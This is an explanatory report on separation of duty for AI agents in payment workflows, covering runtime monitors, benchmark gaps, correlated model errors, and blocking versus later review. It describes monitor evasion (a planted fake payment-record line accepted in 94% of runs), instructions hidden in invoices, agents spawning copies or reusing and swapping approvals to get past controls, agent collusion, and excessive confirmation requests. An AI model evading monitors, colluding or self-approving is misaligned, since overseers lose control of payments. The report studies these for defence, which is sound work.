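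An attacker could easily defeat the new rule. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text of each flagged run, formatted to make the attacker's account look like an entry in the payment records. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94.0% of the flagged banking runs. They fixed this by trusting a name only if one of the agent's lookups had returned it. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule still caught as many attacks and raised no more false alarms. The fix would not help against an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

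For the voucher rule, too, the monitor should identify who prepared voucher 101 only from its own record of the call. If it relied on the text of messages, Tom could plant one naming Harry as the preparer.

### What the recorded runs lacked

Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the benchmarks recorded the fields that history-based rules need. They included a third benchmark, R-Judge, which contains 571 records labelled safe or unsafe.

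| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object identifier | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after the action | None | None | None |

AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals of particular actions, because the user sends a single message at the start and the agent then works alone. But in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the agent must ask before it changes anything, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. τ-bench has no attacks, though, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

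Because timestamps were missing, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about time, such as one that allows an export only within 24 hours of the owner's consent. MonPoly gave the right answers, which shows that it can apply such rules but not that the rules would catch real attacks.

They recommend that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the actor, the object and an approval number. This would be a large improvement, but the list has no separate field for the responsible party, which the voucher rule needs. A benchmark for separation of duty would also need at least two agents, with some pairs belonging to the same person and some to different people.

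### What a formal proof covers

LeanGuard is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. It comes with a proof that, for every possible history, its program reaches the same decision as the mathematical definition of the policy. So if the policy is the voucher rule and the history records that Tom prepared voucher 101, LeanGuard will not allow him to issue the payment. The proof rules out a type of programming error that tests could easily miss.

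The replay study provides a weaker form of the same assurance. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC rules through MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof, and an unrelated monitor called DejaVu. All three flagged 347 attacks, the same number as the researchers' own program. The software almost certainly applied the rules correctly, but the same general rules raised false alarms on 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs.

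A proof about the monitor leaves several other things to trust:

- The written policy has to match what the organisation wants. A language model helped to draft LeanGuard's policies, and people then corrected them by hand.
- Every relevant call has to go through the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues make this an explicit condition of FORGE's guarantee.
- The facts that reach the monitor have to be true and complete, which is FORGE's other condition.
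- The underlying software has to work. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues list the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and the part that infers what a command did, among others.

The third problem occurred in LeanGuard's tests. A separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm changes, and it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations, including one that left out the customer's spending limit. LeanGuard accepted these because they matched the requests, so the calls complied with the policy even though the customer had not agreed to them. Similarly, if the organisation's records listed agent 8 under Harry's name, even a perfectly verified monitor would let Tom pay his own voucher.

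## When two agents count as different parties

Dick, a supervisor, starts two AI agents under separate principals. Agent 5 prepares voucher 103 and agent 6 approves it, so the log contains these entries:

| Sequence number | Principal | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5210 | Agent 5 | Prepare | Voucher 103 |
| 5211 | Agent 6 | Approve | Voucher 103 |

A monitor that compares principals finds two different names, so it reports no violation. But both agents followed Dick's instructions, so he has in effect approved his own voucher.

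The rules in some current systems refer to principals. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that controls which documents AI agents may use. In its stricter mode, the principal who publishes a document must not be its author. The system checks this on the server, so nobody can bypass it by altering the program on their own computer. But if Dick's agents count as separate principals, agent 6 could publish what agent 5 wrote.

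### From principals to responsible parties

Simon and Zurko insisted that organisations must separate duties between users, not just between principals. If *r*(*p*) is the responsible party behind principal *p*, the monitor should pool the steps of every principal with the same responsible party:

*D*(*u*, *o*) = the union of *D*(*p*, *o*) for all *p* with *r*(*p*) = *u*

For voucher 103, this adds agent 5's preparation to Dick's history. A monitor that forbids anyone to both prepare and approve a voucher would then refuse to let agent 6 approve it.

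The result depends on *r* being right, and Simon and Zurko admitted that Adage could not confirm this by itself. The part of Adage that made access decisions dealt only with authenticated principals, so it represented a user only as a set of principals. If agent 5 is missing from Dick's set, the monitor allows an approval it should refuse. If the set wrongly includes one of Harry's agents, the monitor may stop Dick from approving a voucher that Harry prepared.

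Keeping the sets up to date is harder with agents, because one agent can start another. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records every agent's parent in an append-only ledger. Each agent's name also shows its ancestry, so Dick's two agents might be named `dick/main/preparer` and `dick/main/approver`. A human grants the original authority, and an agent can't give a new child more authority than it has. A monitor could use these records to trace both agents back to Dick.

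This should work well for agents inside one such system, but the ledger cannot show that Dick also runs an agent through an outside account. An organisation could reduce this risk by having one office issue all credentials for its payment system and check who is asking for them, but Harry could still lend his credentials to Dick.

An agent may also work for several people. If a shared agent prepares a voucher for Tom and later issues the payment for Harry, the monitor has to record the responsible party for each call. The log would then show two people, although the same agent took both steps.

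### The dispute over automated steps

In his 1990 paper, Sandhu considered whether a single program may take every step in a payment system where programs make the decisions. The approval program might, for example, check that a supplier had delivered the goods. He cited Weber's 1988 auditing textbook for the view that separate steps have no benefit in such a system, and that one program can prepare, approve and issue a payment as long as its programmer does not run it in production.

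Sandhu disagreed. He wanted three separate programs, with a rule that no single programmer may modify all three. The separation would apply to the people who write, maintain and install the programs, rather than to the people who run them.

Sandhu's approach seems safer against a dishonest programmer. If one program does everything, a programmer could make it accept any invoice from a company he secretly owns, and an honest clerk would run it and pay him. If he can change only the approval program, the preparation program might still reject the invoice because no purchase order matches it. But Sandhu's rule would let him change both programs, as long as he left the payment program alone. This is the same gap that let Harry approve his own voucher under the history-based rule.

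Applied to agents, the two views often give different answers:

| What the agents share | One program may do everything | No one may modify every step |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Acceptable if the model's developer does not run the agents | Not acceptable, because the developer can change every step |
| Prompt | Acceptable if its author does not run the agents | Not acceptable, because its author can change every step |
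| Operator | Acceptable if the operator cannot change the agents' instructions | Acceptable if the operator cannot change the agents' instructions |
| Credentials | Acceptable, because one program needs only one identity | Risky, because the log cannot show which agent took which step |

The view that Sandhu cited from Weber depends on a clear difference between writing a program and running it, which is often missing with agents. A clerk who runs an ordinary payment program can choose the invoice but not the rules for accepting it. If Dick can tell an agent to treat a supplier as already checked, he is partly its programmer. A single agent could do all three steps safely only if the people who ran it could supply data but not instructions, and if it ignored any instructions in the data. That is hard to guarantee with current models.

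Taken literally, Sandhu's rule would require models from more than one developer. This may be more than is needed to prevent fraud by employees, since Dick cannot modify a commercial model. A shared prompt is a more realistic danger, because an employee who can edit it could weaken the checks at every step with one sentence.

### What to keep separate

An organisation can separate agents by process, credential, model, operator or accountable human. The operator is whoever configures and runs an agent, and the accountable human answers for what it does.

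| What differs between the two agents | What this can stop | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A false statement in one agent's conversation misleading the other | Dick giving both agents dishonest instructions |
| Credential | A thief taking both steps with one stolen key | Dick using both keys |
| Model | Some mistakes that only one of the models makes | Dick giving both agents dishonest instructions |
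| Operator | One operator reconfiguring both agents | One employee directing both agents |
| Accountable human | One employee taking both steps through different agents | An operator who secretly controls both employees' agents |

To prevent fraud, the voucher rule needs a different accountable human for each agent and, ideally, a different operator. If the same contractor runs Tom's agent and Dick's agent, the contractor could prepare and approve a false voucher without Tom or Dick knowing. Giving the agents different processes, credentials or models does not prevent this.

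Separate processes are enough for some other rules. Eisenach and colleagues forbid any process that can read private data from sending data out, so a step that reads private files gets no network connection. It doesn't matter who started the process, because the aim is to keep the data away from the network.

Even agents with different operators and accountable humans can come under one person's control. Simon and Zurko warned about a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function, that approves its creator's order without the supposed approver's knowledge. Tom could try something similar by hiding an instruction in an invoice that Dick's agent reads. If this worked, the log would correctly list Tom and Dick as different responsible parties, even though Tom controlled both steps. Simon and Zurko's remedy was to make the approver confirm each approval personally.

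### Collusion and shared errors

Two parties collude when they agree to break the rules, whereas in a shared error they make the same mistake without agreeing to. If Dick can use his own agents, he does not have to risk proposing a crime to a colleague. Agents may not provide much deterrence even when different people run them. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack described extensive coordination among OpenAI's agents, which suggests that collusion between agents may not be very difficult.

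According to Simon and Zurko, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each step at random, much as managers chose the RGL250's officers each day. Random selection could also work for agents with different operators. It would do little about shared errors if all the available approvers used the same model, because if one wrongly approved an invoice, the others probably would too.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If two agents each miss a proportion *p* of false vouchers, then:

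*chance that both miss* = *p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*)

Here *φ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the agents always miss the same vouchers. If each agent misses 10%, then 1% get past both when *φ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, because the second agent then catches nothing that the first missed.

A dishonest supplier can also exploit errors that both agents make. If one well-designed false invoice gets past both, the supplier doesn't need an accomplice in the accounts department.

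### How often models make the same mistakes

The most extensive evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

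Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. This suggests that buying two excellent models from different suppliers may provide less protection than it seems. Suppliers' names also may not reveal how similar their models are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

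These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they cannot be used as *φ* in the formula. Some of the agreement could also arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others.

Smaller studies found strong overlap too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. The result was almost the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

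In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, which are probably part of the reason, but the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

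In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) looked for shared errors in longer work. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, but with AI agents writing the programs. The agents used 23 models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening went through a million tests.

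At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agent software did not remove the overlap:

| Pairs in which both programs had some failures | Pairs that failed on exactly the same tests |
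|---|---|
| Same agent software | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different agent software | 87 of 158 (55%) |

Ron and colleagues still found that combining programs helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program.

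None of these experiments involved vouchers, and most of the models tested are no longer the strongest available. But the results are good evidence that an organisation should not assume two models' errors are independent.

### Models that review their own work

An approving agent has to judge another agent's work, so a bias towards its own model's output would make it a worse check. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges, and cites several earlier studies of it. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge often marked a wrong answer as correct because it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company.

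*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions were presented as their own than when identical actions were described neutrally. The effect was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, which is a reason not to have a model prepare and approve a voucher in the same conversation.

The evidence that a fresh conversation is enough is weaker. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had a model review them. The scores below combine the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error:

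| Review by the same model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session | 28.6% |
| First review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

A review in the fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a first review there. Separate processes therefore seem to help a little with errors.

A different model may help more. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing 65. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The material was all in Korean, software matched the findings to the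 errors without a manual check, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model could then revise it. A model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only a reviewer from a different model family significantly improved accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for the reviewer from the other family.

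Self-review did little harm in that experiment because the answering model repeated its correct answer after 15 of 18 mistaken rejections. But in a voucher system, each mistaken refusal would hold up a valid payment, so an agent that refuses many vouchers is not necessarily a good check.

### Counting the parties an action needs

The log shows who took part in an action, but not whether one agent could have done it alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by looking for the smallest groups of principals that can bring about an outcome. A group is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome without anyone else, and minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient.

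One of their examples is a bank that wants to compensate a client. It could set up its system in three ways:

| System | Rule | Minimal sufficient group |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Case Handler has no access to payments | None |
| B | The Case Handler can pay directly | Case Handler |
| C | The Case Handler requests the payment and the Payment Reviewer approves it | Case Handler and Payment Reviewer |

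Systems B and C can both do something that System A cannot, but System C needs two principals to do it. For a whole system, Chen and colleagues count how many outcomes on a list are possible. They then find the smallest group of principals that can bring about each possible outcome, and average the sizes of those groups.

They applied this to 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, with a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading a password file. These are some of the results:

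| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Average smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, normal or planning mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |

Giving Codex full access added only two outcomes. Mainly, it let the agent do alone the 279 things that had needed a second principal. OpenCode's planning mode made no difference to either measure, because it blocks ordinary file editing but still lets the agent change files through shell commands.

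Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. When Codex starts another agent, the new one has the same permissions as the original. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because either agent can act alone, whereas separation requires both to take part. If Dick's agent starts a copy that can also prepare and approve vouchers, the office has two agents that could cheat instead of one.

The figures describe what a configuration makes possible, not what agents usually do. Chen and colleagues also point out that the true smallest group could be smaller than they reported if they missed a way to reach an outcome.

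A more serious limit for separation of duty is that AuthorityLens counts every reviewer as a separate principal, regardless of how independent or careful it is. An organisation could partly correct for this by replacing each principal in a group with the party responsible for it and recounting. If Dick ran both the Case Handler and the Payment Reviewer in System C as agents, the count would fall from two to one. The same correction could reduce Gemini CLI's figure from 2.837 to 1, if the user is responsible for both the agent and the model that reviews it.

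Counting responsible parties would not show whether they had checked anything. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that people accept most of the permission requests its coding agent sends them.

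## Blocked work, stuck tasks and human approvals

Requiring more parties for each payment makes fraud harder, but it also makes it easier for honest work to get stuck. Suppose three people work in an office, and each voucher step is open to two of them:

| Step | Who has permission |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Tom or Dick |
| Approve | Dick or Harry |
| Issue | Tom or Harry |

One person must prepare each voucher, a second must approve it, and a third must issue the payment. Tom prepares voucher 104, and Harry asks to approve it. Harry has permission and has done nothing to this voucher, so a monitor that checks only the history lets him approve it. Now the payment is blocked, because Tom and Harry have each handled the voucher and nobody else is allowed to issue the payment. If Dick had approved the voucher instead, Harry could have issued the payment.

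The permissions allow eight combinations of people, but only two give each step to a different person. Either Tom prepares, Dick approves and Harry issues, or Dick prepares, Harry approves and Tom issues.

According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017), an administrator faced with a stuck task can usually either grant somebody an extra permission, which departs from the policy, or cancel the task, which interrupts the business. For voucher 104, giving Dick permission to issue this one payment might do little harm, because three different people would still have handled the voucher. Letting Tom issue the payment would be much worse, since he prepared the voucher.

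### Looking ahead

A monitor can avoid dead ends by checking, before it allows a step, whether anyone could still complete the remaining steps. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) lists three checks: whether the requester has permission, whether the step would break a constraint, and whether the task could still finish afterwards. Every monitor must handle the first two, but its designers can choose whether to enforce the third.

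In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999) answer the third question by planning ahead. Before a task starts, their software works out the valid ways to assign roles, and where necessary individual people, to the steps. For the office above, the plan would contain the two combinations that work. When Tom prepares voucher 104, the software deletes the combination in which Dick prepares it. In the remaining combination, Dick approves the voucher, so the monitor refuses Harry's request to approve it.

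The plan can become very large. If each of *n* steps is open to *R* roles, planning the roles alone can take time proportional to *R*ⁿ, and planning individuals can take even longer because there are usually far more people than roles. Bertino and colleagues thought this would be acceptable in practice, because most tasks have few steps and an organisation can reuse one role plan for tens of thousands of cases. They also don't plan individuals for any role with enough members. In their example of a tax refund, the clerks' steps need at most two clerks and the office has four, so there will always be enough. The managers' steps could need three people from a role with only two or three members, so the software plans those individually.

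Crampton objected that listing every valid assignment was unlikely to scale. He counted the assignments for a task with five steps and five constraints, then repeatedly doubled the number of staff:

| Staff | Valid assignments | Share of all assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7% |
| 8 | 756 | 16% |
| 16 | 34,000 | 23% |
| 32 | 1,271,616 | 27% |

The monitor also has to store and update a copy of the plan for every case in progress. The last column suggests that this kind of planning takes the most computing resources where it is least useful, because dead ends become less likely as the staff grows.

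Crampton's own method checks only whether a valid assignment still exists. The monitor fills in the people who have already acted, then checks whether two suitable people are available for each pair of steps. For rules that require different people for two steps, the running time grows with the square of the number of steps multiplied by the square of the number of staff. Using this test, the monitor would correctly refuse Harry's approval of voucher 104, because his approval would leave him as the only candidate to issue the payment.

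However, checking steps in pairs can miss a shortage of people. Suppose a different person must do each of the three steps, but the office has only Tom and Dick, who may both do all three. The test finds no problem, because any two steps can go to two different people. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that deciding whether a set of users can complete a workflow is NP-complete, so a test that is always fast will probably be wrong in some cases.

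This difficulty does not arise with ordinary vouchers. When every step needs a different person, the monitor only has to match each remaining step with somebody who has not yet acted, and standard matching algorithms do this quickly even for a large staff. The hard cases are long tasks with rules that separate some pairs of steps but not others. Dos Santos and Ranise describe methods that rely on most tasks having few steps, and others that build the monitor in advance so it does not have to solve a new problem for every request.

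All these methods need to know which steps remain. An AI agent that plans its own work might decide halfway through that a purchase needs a legal review, and by then the only lawyer may already have approved the budget. The monitor could then calculate a new plan, as Bertino and colleagues do when a step fails or people repeat it more often than expected, but there may be no valid plan left.

### When people are away

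Planning ahead is also of little use if someone in the plan is absent. In the office with three staff, one absence stops every voucher. Wang and Li call a workflow's ability to survive absences resiliency. They distinguish three versions, in which people are missing before the task starts, leave during it and don't return, or come and go. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) notes that checking for either of the last two is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones.

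The easiest case is an office where everyone can do every step. If each voucher needs three different people, the office needs five people to keep working when any two are away.

Running more agents does not provide this kind of reserve, because 50 agents run by Tom still count as one party. An outage at one model supplier could also stop every approving agent that uses its models.

### Fresh agents and borrowed passwords

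With voucher 104 stuck, Tom could start a new agent, agent 9, and give it permission to issue payments. If the monitor compared principals rather than responsible parties, Tom could then pay the voucher he had prepared through agent 9. He can start an agent in ten seconds, much faster than he could hire a colleague.

This could even happen by accident. Software that retries a failed task by starting another agent might treat the monitor's refusal as an ordinary failure and keep creating agents until the monitor allowed one to proceed. The monitor should therefore identify who is responsible for a new agent before the agent makes its first call. Voucher 104 would then stay stuck until somebody who had not handled it, or an agent working for that person, took the last step.

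People also look for ways round a rule that stops ordinary work. Nash and Poland expected staff to borrow passwords during lunch breaks. The only authorised person in the office then might already have acted on some of the pending invoices, and the work often could not wait. They drew on experience of commercial systems but gave no figures for how often this happened.

A borrowed password does more damage than one bad payment, because it puts a false name in the log. If Tom pays voucher 104 under the login of Jerry, another supervisor, the log shows three different people handling the voucher and an auditor finds nothing wrong. Tom could do the same with agents by using the credentials of Jerry's agent. Openly reassigning a step to a colleague is also a weak control, but the audit trail at least records it.

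### A test of the trade-off

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how many harmful actions a set of controls stopped and how many legitimate ones it refused. The September 2026 study concerns an agent that can run commands and change files on a computer. Four roles stand between the agent and the operating system:

- A planner drafts each action.
- A policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
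- An executor checks the approval again, then runs the action.
- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and the agent can use it only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that an agent could get approval for one script and replace it with another, and could sometimes reuse an old approval.

The test set had 313 cases. There were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 faults, such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised actions could not have run on any system, so the main results cover the other 117:

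| Controls | Disguised actions that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating system feature that limits which files a program can change. The sandbox, rather than the division into roles, provided the last 23 percentage points of the improvement. It also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the agent's working folder, so matching the two settings might prevent most of these refusals.

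The system did worse on openly dangerous actions. Jing reports that the final version wrongly allowed 23.0%, apparently of the 74 cases in that group. However, this includes actions that the gate would have referred to a person, all of which Jing counts as carried out, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent approves its own request.

That assumption is cautious about attacks but generous about ordinary work, because Jing counts a harmless task as a success even if it has to wait for a manager. In the real system, a request that nobody answers in time is refused. The main results do not include the number of approvals people would have to give, so legitimate work could be delayed much more than six refusals in 54 tasks suggests.

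Jing also tried instructing three models to require approval for dangerous actions. On ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked a person to confirm 62.7% of its calls and Claude Opus 5 asked for 28.0%, which would mean many interruptions. Together, the three models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions. This figure also counts a request for approval as permission, so it overstates how often the models would have acted without asking.

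The study has other weaknesses. Jing is an independent researcher who designed the system, the cases and the scoring, although the cases were fixed before testing began. All the tests used one Windows computer, and the longest lasted a day. The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real one, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) did what the attacker wanted. The simulation had predicted a different five, so it was a poor guide to which attacks would succeed, even though the two rates were similar.

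The four roles are a static separation between parts of the software, and no test checked whether a party that had already taken one step on an object could take another. The results are therefore useful evidence about the downsides of blocking actions, but not about history-based rules. Jing mentions a warning from the company Kovrr that agents can get round separation of duties by routing approvals through each other, but the study did not cover such collusion.

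### Blocking or finding out later

An organisation can enforce the voucher rule before each payment or look for violations in the log afterwards. The check takes very little time, so most of the delay from blocking comes from wrongful refusals and waiting for people. Checking the log later lets the work continue, but it is useful mainly when the organisation can still undo the harm.

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 payments, of which ten break the rule and lose $5,000 each. If it finds all ten afterwards and recovers 40% of the money, it still loses $30,000. Blocking would have prevented that loss, but each wrongful refusal costs the organisation $20 in delays. With these invented figures, the result depends on the rate of false alarms:

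| Valid payments wrongly refused | Cost of the delays | Loss that blocking prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About $4,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% | About $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 29.3% | About $58,500 | $30,000 |

Kekatos and colleagues found the last rate for general rules on harmless runs. Rules that inaccurate are better used to choose payments for later review than to block them. A rule that nobody may pay a voucher they prepared is better used to block payments. It should cause far fewer false alarms, because it wrongly refuses a payment only when the records are wrong.

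The steps on a voucher also differ in how easily the organisation can undo them:

| Step | Can the organisation undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Yes, by voiding the voucher | Record it immediately and review it later |
| Amend | Usually, until payment | Record it immediately and require a new approval |
| Approve | Yes, until payment | Check it immediately if possible, and always before payment |
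| Issue | Often not | Block it if it breaks the rule |

Even where a later review is enough, the monitor has to record the step immediately, because the check before payment depends on that record. Later review is also better for catching patterns that no single request reveals, such as a buyer splitting a large purchase into several small ones.

Sometimes the organisation can delay the irreversible part of an action. If an office sends its payments to the bank at 5 p.m., a review at 4 p.m. can still stop one that an agent issued at noon. Without such a delay, an agent that issues a payment every minute could make 1,440 payments between daily reviews.

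Later detection also fails if the log has lost the relevant entries. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 31% of the entries. Adding a lock fixed this but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

### Keeping the rules up to date

The people who know which combinations of steps are dangerous often cannot write formal rules. In *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (2001), Botha and Eloff considered the formal language of Bertino and colleagues unsuitable for such people. They proposed that administrators instead list the users, roles, permissions and tasks that conflict. For example, an administrator could record that John and Jack are brothers, so that neither may approve the other's orders. Such a list is easy to write, but somebody has to find out about these relationships and update the list as people join, leave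 and marry.

Rules that are sensible on their own can also interact in unexpected ways. In one of Crampton's examples, an employee called *b* has permission for the third of five steps but can never use it:

1. Only *a*, the most senior employee, may take step 2.
2. Somebody else must take step 5, so *a* cannot do it.
3. Whoever takes step 5 must be senior to whoever took step 3.
4. With *a* excluded, nobody senior to *b* is available for step 5. If *b* took step 3, the task could never finish.

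Adding a second employee at *a*'s level solves the problem. If that person later left, the problem would come back, even though nobody had changed a rule.

Agents add to this work because somebody has to decide which voucher step each new tool performs, and check that decision again when a developer renames the tool or adds an option to it. The mismatch between Jing's gate and sandbox shows that two reasonable sets of rules can together block legitimate work.

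Before adopting a rule, an organisation could replay last year's voucher logs against it and count how many vouchers it would have blocked or left stuck. Dos Santos and Ranise also describe a method by Holderer and colleagues that compares a stuck task with past tasks that finished, then uses the closest match to complete it. This could help an administrator find somebody to take the next step, but the monitor should still check that person's history on the current voucher.

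### Emergency overrides

Suppose voucher 104 is for a hospital's oxygen, and the supplier will stop deliveries unless the payment arrives tonight. Tom prepared the voucher, Harry approved it and Dick is unreachable. Jerry is at another site and can talk to Tom and Harry by phone but cannot use the payment system. Crampton mentions that researchers have considered letting a monitor set constraints aside when a task cannot otherwise finish. Here, Jerry could authorise an override, which the monitor would log like any other action:

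```
action:          override
object:          voucher 104
permits:         Tom to issue the payment
rule set aside:  three different people per voucher
granted by:      Jerry
reason:          oxygen delivery, Dick unreachable
limits:          one payment, $500, expires 22:00
```

Jerry has not handled the voucher, so a third person is still involved, though he has probably not seen the invoice. Neither Tom nor any agent working for him should be able to grant the override. The entry should also leave the earlier history unchanged. If the monitor removed Tom's name from the preparation to let the payment through, an auditor could no longer tell that he had taken both steps.

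An agent may ask for an override, but the person who decides should see the payee and amount in a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Jing warns that people can be persuaded to give an agent wider access, but did not test how often this happens. When no person was available, Jing's sandbox refused the agent's one request for wider access. Refusing by default is safe for most payments, but not for the payment for the oxygen.

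Somebody other than Tom or Jerry should review the override the next day, while the organisation may still be able to recover the money. The organisation should also count its overrides. If one voucher in five needs an override, the office probably has too few people or the wrong rule, and whoever grants the overrides may soon stop reading the requests.
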